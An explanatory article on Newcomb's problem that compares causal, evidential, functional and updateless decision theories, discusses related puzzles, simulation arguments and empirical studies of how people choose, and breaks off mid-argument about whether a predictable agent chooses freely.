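# Newcomb's problem, the decision procedure an agent runs, and what the agent should do

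## What is Newcomb's problem, and what do the main theories of choice recommend?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among acts when it is unsure of their results. The agent may take one box or two, and a reliable predictor has already put money in the boxes according to a forecast of that choice. Two principles that agree in almost every other case recommend different acts here. One is to choose the act with the highest expected value, and the other is never to choose an act that does worse than another whatever the facts turn out to be. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about which act is rational, and about whether "rational" should apply to the act at all or to the way of deciding that led to it.

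### The boxes and the order of events

In Newcomb's problem, as Nozick (1991) restated it in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, an agent may take two boxes or only the second. The first box holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A being has predicted the choice, and the agent has great confidence in its predictions. The being put the million in the second box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this, and the being knows that the agent knows.

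Both boxes were opaque in the 1969 version (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). Most later writers make the $1,000 visible, which makes the problem easier to picture without changing its structure. Taking only the opaque box is called "one-boxing", and taking both boxes is called "two-boxing".

| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
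|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

At time 0, the agent has a decision procedure, which is the process or algorithm it uses to make choices. At time 1, the predictor examines the agent, forecasts its choice and fills the boxes. At time 2, the agent chooses. Nothing the agent does at time 2 affects what happens at time 1, and the predictor does not see the future. If its forecasts are good, that is because something it can detect at time 1 is correlated with what agents do at time 2.

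The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states conditions that most discussions omit. The agent must have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and must be free to change its mind. If all the thinking came earlier, it could cause the prediction. The agent also plays only once and cares only about the money. Nozick added that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who will choose by tossing a coin. Neal sees no good reason for this rule, but he thinks it rarely matters in the standard problem, because each of the usual arguments favours one act outright.

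### The two arguments

The case for one-boxing is a calculation of expected value, that is, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Let q be the probability that the forecast is correct, the same for agents who take one box and agents who take two. Then:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000q
- two-boxing: 1,001,000(1 − q) + 1,000q, which simplifies to 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000

One-boxing comes out ahead once q exceeds 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. At q = 0.99 the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. (The sums treat each extra dollar as equally valuable. Someone who doubts that can adjust the prizes until the values stand in the same ratios.)

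The case for two-boxing rests on the contents of the boxes being fixed before the agent chooses. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Either way, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. Decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing, and the argument does not depend on the predictor's accuracy.

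However, dominance reasoning can lead to bad choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying affects it. Dominance reasoning is reliable only if the states in the columns of the table do not depend on the act.

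Most of the dispute is about the sense in which the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's choice. They depend on it statistically, since full boxes go with one-boxers, but not causally. Schmidtz and Wright show that the dominance argument depends on how the table is drawn. If the two columns are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken", one-boxing yields $1,000,000 or $0, while two-boxing yields $1,000 or $1,001,000. Neither row is better in both columns, so the argument no longer applies. A two-boxer can reply that this second table repeats the student's error, because once the forecast is in place, the agent's own choice makes it correct or mistaken, so the columns no longer describe facts beyond the agent's influence.

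Few people seem to trust either argument completely. Nozick illustrated this by varying the amount in the first box. The dominance argument applies equally well if that box holds one dollar, or one cent, yet he thought few people would then take both boxes. At 99 percent accuracy, the expected-value argument favours one-boxing as long as the first box holds less than $980,000, yet he thought few would be comfortable leaving $900,000 behind. Nozick offered no survey to support these impressions, but they fit the long stalemate.

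### Evidential and causal decision theory

Each argument has a general theory of choice behind it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose choice would be the best news about the results. For an act A and possible outcomes O, it ranks acts by

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × u(O)

where u(O) is the utility of an outcome, a number for how much the agent values it, and P(O | A) is the probability of that outcome conditional on the agent's doing A. In Newcomb's problem the probability of a full box conditional on one-boxing is q, and conditional on two-boxing it is 1 − q. Put those in and the formula gives the expected-value argument line by line.

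Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act expected to cause the best results. It has several formulations, which agree about Newcomb's problem. In the one David Lewis published in 1981, the agent first lists the ways the world might be as regards what its acts would and would not bring about. Lewis called these dependency hypotheses. Writing K for each of them, the agent ranks acts by

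U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K & A)

Here the probability of K is not conditional on the act. In Newcomb's problem, the two relevant hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. If the agent's probability for "full" is p, one-boxing scores 1,000,000p and two-boxing scores 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing scores 1,000 more whatever p is, which is the dominance argument again.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the difference between EDT and CDT in statistical terms. An agent following EDT compares the average outcome among people who do the act with the average among those who don't. An agent following CDT compares the average outcome if an outside intervention made everyone do the act with the average if it made everyone not do it. The two comparisons agree when the act is correlated with an outcome only because it causes that outcome.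 They can differ when an earlier factor influences both the act and the outcome.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

Two newer theories also recommend one-boxing, but for different reasons than EDT. Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function its decision computes, wherever that function is computed. If the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, that model computes the same function, so the agent evaluates one-boxing on the assumption that the predictor forecast it.

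Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. It tells an agent to choose among policies, which are rules that assign an act to each situation the agent may meet. The agent should follow the policy that looked best given the beliefs it had before observing anything, even if a later observation makes another act look better.

### Three companion cases

Newcomb's problem distinguishes CDT from the other theories, but telling those theories apart requires further cases. Yudkowsky and Soares present three, with payoffs that match Newcomb's.

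In the smoking lesion problem, which comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes some people love smoking, and 99 percent of people with the lesion develop a fatal lung cancer, compared with 1 percent of everyone else. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth the equivalent of $1,000,000. The agent cannot observe or control whether it has the lesion.

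Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Under EDT, refraining is then worth 990,000 and smoking 11,000, the same as in Newcomb's problem at 99 percent accuracy, so EDT recommends refraining. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking adds 1,000 and doesn't change the chance of cancer. Most people agree with CDT here. Nozick had already used a similar example in 1969, about a man who may have inherited both a disease and a leaning towards academic life from his father. The man should not become an athlete in the hope that he had a different father. FDT also recommends smoking, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of the agent's reasoning.

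Defenders of EDT can respond with the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed. It holds that an agent with the lesion can notice its own craving. The craving is already evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence, so EDT permits smoking. The same reasoning leads EDT to two-box in Newcomb's problem, which is a drawback for a committed one-boxer.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city only if it will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once the agent is in the city, paying causes nothing good, so CDT says not to pay. EDT agrees, because the agent already knows it is safe and paying would only be evidence that it has lost $1,000.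 Agents who foresee that they will reason this way cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver nearly always leaves them. If her accuracy is the same for honest and dishonest passengers, the expected loss is about $11,000 for an agent that would pay and $990,000 for one that would not. FDT says to pay, and so does UDT, because paying is part of the policy that looked best before the rescue.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees two full boxes, CDT recommends taking both, for the same reason as before. This time EDT also recommends taking both, because the agent can see the million and is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, whatever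 the predictor forecast. FDT and UDT recommend taking only the second box.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | one-box | one-box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | don't pay | don't pay | pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | two-box | two-box | one-box |

The table omits UDT because its verdict in the smoking lesion depends on how one calculates a policy's expected results. The agent observes nothing before choosing in that problem, so going back to its earlier beliefs changes nothing.

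Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the hitchhiker and the transparent problem are the same problem described differently. In each, someone gives a benefit worth a million only to an agent that will later give up a thousand for no further gain. Yet many people would pay the driver in the first and take both boxes in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference, or that people pay because betraying a rescuer seems wrong. That may be a good reason to pay, but the stated payoffs don't include it.

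Neal notes that in the transparent problem, a perverse agent could resolve to take both boxes if the second is full and only one if it is empty, so any forecast of its actual choice would be wrong. Drescher's version avoids this because the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes.

### Could anyone stage it?

Some philosophers have dismissed Newcomb's problem as science fiction. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, wrote in 2014 that no real person has ever faced it or ever will. In 2018, José Luis Bermúdez asked for a fully described case in which a sensible person would have the required beliefs. Neal takes up that challenge in a paper of August 2026, and the low threshold of 0.5005 makes this feasible. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. Neal doubts this, and the formulas for EDT and CDT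 conflict at 60 percent as they do at 99.

Neal's predictor sorts people by ordinary facts such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Groups like these differ on average in nearly everything, so they very probably differ in how often they one-box. The experimenters run sham sessions to measure the difference, because people often don't do what they say they would. They tell volunteers that the predictor has some accuracy, perhaps bribe others to pose as past participants who can vouch for it, and watch what each group chooses. If the results would not support the announced accuracy, they try again with new volunteers and a lower figure. They begin the real sessions once they can achieve the accuracy they announce.

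Suppose that 80 percent of people belong to a group in which 5 percent one-box, and the other 20 percent to a group in which 55 percent do. A predictor that always goes with the group's majority correctly predicts about 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. A different predictor could even out these rates by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger one. Its accuracy would then be about 77 percent for both one-boxers and two-boxers. At that accuracy, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

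Newcomb's problem arises only if the participants don't know too much. A contestant who knows her category and how the predictor treats it can work out the chance that the opaque box is full before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Neal raises this objection to a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an interviewer asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy, and she later takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. She could have deduced that it was empty from her classmates' habits, so she never faced Newcomb's problem.

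Neal thinks the procedure would probably settle on an accuracy above 0.5005, though he accepts that this is an empirical question. A 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gives him some support. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session, and 65 percent took one box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Those figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. The stakes were also small, at around a dollar.

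Neal's larger aim is to defend two-boxing. He argues that once we picture how the prediction is actually made, common sense about causes applies as usual. Somebody decided what to put in the box based on facts like the participant's height and schooling, and declining the $1,000 will not change its contents. He makes an exception for near-perfect prediction, which he believes would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, a participant cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, her choice to take one box causes the predictor to fill it, and so even CDT recommends one-boxing.

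The staging is the more secure half of Neal's argument because it answers the complaint that the problem is unreal. But an evidential decision theorist can accept every detail and still favour one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $770,000 against $231,000 for two-boxing. Neal's defence therefore depends on readers finding the causal reasoning compelling once they see how the prediction is made, and a convinced one-boxer may not. The staged version may be more awkward for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent should one-box because the predictor models its reasoning, but should smoke in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion does not. A predictor that uses height and school records seems much more like the lesion, so FDT may well recommend two-boxing in the staged version.

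### Describing choices, judging them and improving them

Shafir and Tversky's 65 percent measures what people chose, not what they should have chosen. Psychologists who study judgment distinguish three kinds of theory, and Baron (2012) gives the usual definitions in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*. Descriptive theories explain how people choose. Normative theories supply the standard for evaluating choices, which is in effect how an ideal agent would choose. Prescriptive theories are designs for helping real agents choose better, and Baron likens them to engineering. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, added the prescriptive kind to the older two because they wanted to help real people rather than "imaginary, idealized, super-rational people without psyches".

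In Newcomb's problem, the descriptive question is which boxes people or machines take and how they choose. The normative question is which act is rational for an agent facing the boxes at time 2. The prescriptive question is how to advise, train or build an agent that may meet such predictors. Much of the useful work on this last question would be done at time 0, before the predictor has examined anything.

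Baron warns against confusing how people choose with how they should choose. A theorist who assumes that people are rational and derives the standard from their behaviour will conclude that nobody ever errs. Neal's use of Shafir and Tversky illustrates how easily one can move from describing behaviour to judging it. They found that some people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they don't know what the other player has done, but would defect if they knew, whatever the other player had chosen. Shafir and Tversky suggested that uncertainty might produce one-boxing in the same way. That would explain why some people one-box, but calling it a mistake also requires a normative premise. The premise that uncertainty should not change a choice people would make whatever they learned is close to the dominance principle that one-boxers reject.

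Normative and prescriptive answers can also differ. In Baron's example, an agent that stops to calculate expected utility may lose more from the delay than it gains from the answer, so a rough rule can serve it better even when judged by expected utility. The difference is starker in Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can hold that two-boxing is the rational act at time 2 and still advise anyone who has not yet met the predictor to become disposed to one-box.

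## What does an agent's choice reveal about the procedure it runs?

A causal decision theorist who took that advice would have become a one-boxer before meeting the predictor, and at time 2 she would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that follows EDT and calculates the expected values on the spot would do the same. Someone who saw only the choice could not tell these two agents apart, and other explanations would fit just as well. The agent may follow FDT, or it may be a simple machine that always takes only the opaque box, without weighing anything. It may even follow CDT without a prior commitment, and one-box because it suspects that it exists only inside the predictor's simulation.

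A single choice shows what an agent's procedure does in one situation. The agent could be running any procedure that makes the same choice there, even if those procedures choose differently in other situations.

### A causal reasoner that may be a simulation

The simulation case is the one in which Neal accepts that CDT recommends one-boxing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already defended the reasoning in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). A person could base the choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an even number of letters, so Aaronson infers that a reliable predictor must hold a model detailed enough to be a second copy of the person, and that someone looking at the boxes can't rule out being that copy. He considers himself a one-boxer, and this is the only justification that makes sense to him.

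Let s be the agent's credence (its degree of belief) that it is the simulation. Suppose that, whichever of the two it is, it wants the real participant to end up with as much money as possible. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If it is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is therefore

1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s)

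The advantage of taking one box is positive once s exceeds 1,000/1,001,000, or about one in a thousand. An agent that is 99.8 percent sure of being real should still take one box. At s = 0.5, the advantage is $499,500.

The result depends on the agent's goals as well as its beliefs. Neal considers a participant who might be a simulation and who, if so, cares nothing for the real participant. A simulation will end soon after it chooses, whatever it does, so the choice matters to the participant only if it is real, and in that case CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the two participants have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which it is. He may be right about people, but nothing obvious stops a designer from building an agent that values only money it receives itself.

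The right value of s is less clear when the predictor often makes mistakes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, model a predictor with 75 percent accuracy as one that tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and acts on the result. The agent therefore faces the boxes once on heads and twice on tails. The Sleeping Beauty puzzle has the same structure, and philosophers disagree about its probabilities. "Halfers" leave the probability of tails at one half, because the agent faces the boxes at least once either way. They divide that half equally between the real agent and the simulation, so s is 1/4. "Thirders" give equal credence to all three situations the agent might be in, so s is 1/3. Both values are far above one in a thousand.

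The same model works for lower accuracies. If the predictor simulates the agent with probability x and otherwise fills the box at random, its accuracy is (1 + x)/2. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is x/(1 + x). This reaches the threshold for one-boxing when x is 0.001, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5005, the same accuracy at which EDT switches to one-boxing. The match holds for any pair of prizes. For a halfer, the switch comes slightly later, at about 0.501. So if a thirder follows CDT and believes that the predictor works this way, an experimenter could not tell them from an EDT agent by varying the accuracy and the prizes.

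Cooper and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which the predictor, and anything else that tracks the agent, responds smoothly to changes in the agent's policy. In every such case, there are beliefs the agent could hold about which copy it is that would make CDT permit the policy that looks best in advance by EDT's standard. CDT may permit other policies too, and the result can fail if the predictor's response jumps. Even so, an observer who can attribute any such beliefs to an agent will find it hard to show that the agent doesn't follow CDT.

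### Patterns across several problems

An observer can learn more by watching the same agent in several problems. The table shows what various agents choose in Newcomb's problem and two related problems.

| Agent | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook CDT | two-box | smoke | don't pay |
| Textbook EDT | one-box | refrain | don't pay |
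| FDT | one-box | smoke | pay |
| CDT, committed in advance wherever that helps | one-box | smoke | pay |
| CDT, suspecting that predictors simulate it | one-box | smoke | pay, if it suspects the driver too |
| EDT, aware of its own inclinations | two-box | smoke | don't pay |
| Hard-wired one-boxer | one-box | either | either |

Textbook CDT, textbook EDT and FDT each produce a different pattern of choices across Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, and the hitchhiker provides a further check. But each of the less tidy agents can make the same choices as one of these three.

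Yudkowsky and Soares explain why a CDT agent that can commit in advance would behave like an FDT agent. If offered a binding commitment to one-box before the predictor examines it, a CDT agent would accept, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. In the smoking lesion problem, it would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, because the commitment has no effect on the lesion. The agent's response to an offer of commitment is therefore better evidence of its procedure than its later choice. A CDT agent would pay for the commitment to one-box, whereas an FDT agent has no reason to pay because it would one-box anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares think an EDT agent can also be identified by what it would pay for. In the transparent Newcomb problem, it would pay for a blindfold, because seeing a full box would lead it to take both.

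Another test is to change how the predictor works while keeping its accuracy the same. For example, the predictor might look only at height and schooling. Few people would suspect that they were simulations run by such a predictor, so a CDT agent that one-boxed because of that suspicion should take both boxes once it learns the method. A textbook EDT agent should still one-box. FDT may well recommend two-boxing here too, so this test identifies EDT agents but does not separate FDT agents from CDT agents that suspected they were simulations.

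An agent's choice in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma might show whether it runs FDT or CDT. Two people who reason in the same way sit in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An FDT agent cooperates because it treats both choices as the output of one function. A CDT agent defects if it knows which player it is and cares only about its own money. However, Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps think it might be anything that is certain to act as it does, even something that isn't literally a simulation. A CDT agent that thought this way could also cooperate.

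### Beliefs and goals

All these tests assume that the observer knows what the agent believes and wants. An agent that doesn't smoke may follow EDT, or it may follow CDT and think that smoking causes cancer. An agent that pays the driver may follow FDT, or it may care about keeping its word. A one-boxer may follow CDT and think that its choice might retroactively change the contents of the box. With the standard prizes, CDT recommends one-boxing if the agent's credence in this is above one in a thousand.

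Inferring an agent's procedure from its choice is one case of a problem about using decision theory to interpret behaviour. Buchak (2009) reviews Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, which distinguishes three uses of the theory. Agents use it to guide their choices, and theorists use it both to assess choices and to explain or predict them. An explanation has to attribute beliefs and desires to the agent, and nobody can observe these directly. The interpreter therefore assumes that the agent is rational and looks for beliefs and desires that would make the behaviour reasonable.

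In Newcomb's problem, assuming that the agent is reasonable is not specific enough, because the theories disagree about what is reasonable. An interpreter who assumes the agent follows EDT can explain one-boxing with ordinary beliefs, such as that the predictor is accurate and that money is good. An interpreter who assumes CDT has to add another belief, such as the agent's suspicion that it is being simulated. The CDT explanation is more complicated, which counts against it if we know nothing else about the agent, but Aaronson says it is the correct explanation in his case.

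We want to know what causes an agent to choose as it does. Buchak reports Bermúdez's objection that preferences cannot explain this if they are defined as whatever the agent's choices reveal, so defining them that way doesn't help here.

The observer must also decide which outcomes count as different. If only the stated payoffs matter, people who would pay the driver but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem match none of the three theories. If cheating a rescuer counts as a worse outcome in itself, CDT and EDT can each recommend paying the driver and taking both boxes. Bermúdez discusses a rule from the philosopher John Broome, which treats two outcomes as different only if the difference could make it rational to prefer one of them. To apply this rule, the observer must already have a view about which preferences are rational, so working out how an agent chooses depends partly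 on a view about how it should choose.

Bermúdez concludes that no version of decision theory can serve all three purposes at once, and ultimately that none can serve even one. Buchak finds the first conclusion mostly convincing but doubts the second. She thinks a theory can be a sound standard for assessing an agent even when the agent could not use it to deliberate. If she is right, choices that meet a theory's standard would not show that the agent used the theory to make them.

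### What the agent knows about itself

An EDT agent that knows its own inclinations can make the same choices as a textbook CDT agent in all three problems. This follows from Eells's tickle defence, and a worked example shows how.

Suppose that half of all people have the smoking lesion, that the lesion always produces a craving, and that nothing else does. Ninety percent of people with the craving smoke, compared with 10 percent of those without it. An EDT agent that ignores its cravings treats smoking as strong evidence of the lesion. With the earlier payoffs, it values smoking at 109,000 and refraining at 892,000, so it refrains.

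Now suppose that the agent notices a craving. It already knows that it has the lesion, so the agent learns nothing more from smoking. Smoking is worth 11,000 and refraining is worth 10,000. If the agent notices that it has no craving, smoking is worth 991,000 and refraining is worth 990,000. Either way, smoking is better by the 1,000 that the agent gets from it, as CDT holds.

In 1982 Eells gave a general argument for this, which Neal quotes. An underlying cause such as a lesion can affect what rational people do by changing their beliefs and desires, but Eells held that it cannot affect which decision rule they use. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires would then learn nothing more about the cause from its choice. Neal replies that the argument works only if everyone involved is perfectly rational and has already settled on the right decision rule, and the long dispute over Newcomb's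 problem shows that people haven't settled on one.

Neal describes a different lesion, which makes people more likely to adopt a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. No craving comes before the decision, so the decision is the agent's first evidence that it has the lesion. EDT then seems to recommend refraining, while CDT still recommends smoking. The two theories could therefore give different recommendations even to agents with good self-knowledge, provided that those agents believed the story.

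### Functions, algorithms and physical systems

The phrase "the procedure an agent runs" can refer to three levels. The most abstract is an input-output function, which specifies what the agent would do in each situation. An algorithm is a series of steps that computes the function. A physical system, such as a brain or a computer, carries out the steps. For example, a child can work out six times seven by adding six sevens or by remembering a multiplication table. These are different algorithms for the same function, and the child could carry out either one on paper or in her head.

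An agent's choices are direct evidence only about the function it computes from situations to actions. Even a complete record of what it would do in every situation would not show which algorithm it runs. An engineer could list an FDT agent's choice in every problem it will ever meet, then build a machine that looks up its choices in the list. The machine would make the same choices as the FDT agent without reasoning about predictors. To tell the two apart, an observer would need other evidence, such as how long they take to choose, what errors they make when hurried, or what happens inside them.

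How much the agent's algorithm matters depends on the purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators. The calculators may have different designs, but if both work, both will give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. Likewise, a predictor needs only to get the agent's function from situations to choices right. But someone who wants to know whether the agent reasons about causes or about evidence needs to know the algorithm.

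The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm an agent runs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the sign means there what it means here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then outputs its negative, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill sees no deeper fact that decides between these descriptions, because which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs.

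He directs this objection at FDT, which requires there to be a fact about whether the predictor and the agent run the same algorithm. If he is right, it also affects anyone who asks which decision procedure an agent runs. He acknowledges that philosophers have tried to say when a physical process performs a given computation, and he thinks a convincing account would be the best reply. But he worries that most accounts require only some mapping between physical and computational states, and such mappings are plentiful. For example, part of the US economy might happen to match the structure of an agent's algorithm.

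Writers on physical computation usually respond by requiring more than a mapping. David Chalmers, for instance, argued in the 1990s that a system implements a computation only if it would also have gone through the right states from other starting points and with other inputs. An economy that happened to match one run of an algorithm would almost certainly fail this test. But the foreign calculator passes it under both interpretations, so we can't use the test to decide between them.

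Another reply is to look at how the outputs connect to everything else. If shopkeepers in the foreign land hand over seven coins when the display shows "−7", that is good evidence that the sign marks a positive number there. MacAskill could answer that this is still an interpretation. But it isn't an arbitrary one, because it depends on what the shopkeepers do.

The argument seems weakest at the level of the function, because the outputs of a decision procedure are acts, and taking one box has the same effect whatever notation anyone uses. The argument is harder to answer at the level of the algorithm. An EDT agent calculates how likely the box is to be full given that it takes one box, while a CDT agent calculates how likely the box would be to be full if it were to take one box. An observer who finds a number inside the agent that could be either of these can't tell which it is from the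 number alone. The observer would have to see how the number changes as the agent learns about causes and correlations, and how it affects the agent's choices in other problems.

### What people say and do

Most of the evidence about people consists of their answers to a question. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 1,785 philosophers responded to a questionnaire that included "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Of these, 714 skipped the item or were not familiar enough with it. Among the other 1,071, 31 percent accepted or leaned towards one box, 39 percent accepted or leaned towards two, and 31 percent gave some other answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis of the same survey, reports that among 48 specialists in decision theory, 21 percent favoured one box and 73 percent favoured two.

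The specialists' answers may show that studying the arguments leads people to two-box, or that two-boxers are more likely to become decision theorists. Neither figure shows how the respondents make decisions. Followers of EDT and FDT would both have chosen "one box", and so presumably would Aaronson, whose reasoning is causal. A respondent who chose "two boxes" was judging an imaginary case, and might take only one box in a real one. She may think two-boxing is rational but be unable to give up the million, or she may have resolved years ago to one-box if she ever met such a predictor.

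*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that most people in the older samples from other groups one-boxed. In 1974, *Scientific American* invited its readers to write in about the problem, and 483 of the 652 who replied (74 percent) said they would one-box. These readers were not a random sample, and they had just read an article that set out an argument for each side. In the first controlled study, in 1979, 17 of 19 participants one-boxed, but they may have thought that their choice could affect the earlier prediction.

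Shafir and Tversky used an invented prediction program in their 1992 experiment partly to rule out that belief, and 65 percent of their participants still one-boxed. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 or none. They told participants that the program was "developed recently at MIT" and very successful, and that 92 percent of those who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. Participants told the experimenter their choice and then pressed a key to see the result. Under EDT, the expected score is 230 points for one-boxing and 62.5 for two-boxing, so the majority chose as EDT recommends.

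Their choice doesn't show that they used EDT. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky attributed it to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the box without believing that they can. Arif Ahmed has suggested that participants thought the program was detecting their initial inclinations. If so, the tickle defence applies, and under EDT they should have taken both boxes once they had noticed those inclinations. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this. He also notes that the stakes were small and that participants had already answered dozens of questions in a session of about 40 minutes, so many of them may not have thought much about the choice.

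*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* also describes two newer studies. A majority of participants one-boxed in the first. In the second, which did more to rule out the idea that the choice affects the past, a majority two-boxed. The paper suggests that this difference between the studies explains their results. If so, some of the one-boxers in the older samples were probably reasoning about causes, but with unusual beliefs about what causes what.

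The same paper tested whether two-boxers think as causal decision theorists do. A causal decision theorist who woke up with no memory of her choice would hope to learn that she had one-boxed, because she would then almost certainly be rich, but she would still two-box if she had to choose. The two-boxers in the studies did not distinguish good news from a good choice in this way. Their choices matched CDT, but their wider preferences did not match what CDT's defenders describe.

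The largest recent experiments, reported in Naito and Shirado's *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), paid people according to their choices in four studies with 1,305 participants. In the basic task, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Some participants were told that an AI had predicted their choice, but not how accurate it was. No AI had actually made a prediction. Others were told that a random device had filled the box. In the first study, 41 of 100 people one-boxed with the AI and 26 of 100 with the random device. In the second, with 601 people, 42 to 45 percent one-boxed with the AI and 15 percent with the random device.

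Naito and Shirado interpret the increase as a shift from causal to evidential reasoning, but the participants' stated beliefs make this doubtful. With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. On average, participants in the AI conditions of the second study put its accuracy at about 62 percent, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Some one-boxers may have put it above two-thirds, but an EDT agent with the average belief would have taken both boxes. Naito and Shirado recognise that beliefs about accuracy don't explain the choices by themselves, so they add a second factor, a tendency to act as one expects to act. They infer this tendency partly from the choices it is meant to explain.

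The results with the random device are also hard to fit into a neat classification. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes when chance alone has filled them, yet between 15 and 26 percent of people took only one and gave up a dollar. Some may have misunderstood the task, and one-boxers in the first two studies also tended to be more willing to take risks. If the same tendencies were present in the AI conditions, they would account for a third or more of the one-boxing there.

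In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each. For one group, the supposed AI predicted two-boxing every time, so Box B was always empty. One-boxing became less common over time, but 31 percent of the group still took only Box B in the last round.

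## If the choice can be predicted, is there anything the agent should do?

The people in these experiments could choose as they liked, because nobody had really predicted anything. In Newcomb's problem the forecast is real and usually right. Some people infer that the agent has no choice left to make at time 2, so it is a mistake to ask which act it should choose. Their argument runs like this:

1. An agent chooses an act freely only if, by trying, it could make every forecast of the act no better than a guess.
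2. The predictor in Newcomb's problem beats guessing however hard the agent tries to prevent it.
3. So the agent does not choose freely between one box and two.
4. "Should" makes sense only for an agent that chooses freely.
5. So nothing is the right choice at time 2, just as there is nothing that a circuit "should" output once an engineer has wired it.

On this argument, a successful forecast counts against freedom only if the agent had a reason to prove it wrong. If a friend predicts that you will get up tomorrow, she will almost certainly be right, but you have no wish to prove her wrong. Suppose instead she bets you $100,000 that, every day for a month, she can predict which side of the bed you will get out of the next day, and that she will be right more than three times in four. You now have a strong reason to be unpredictable. If she still wins, then on this argument you were not choosing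 the side freely.

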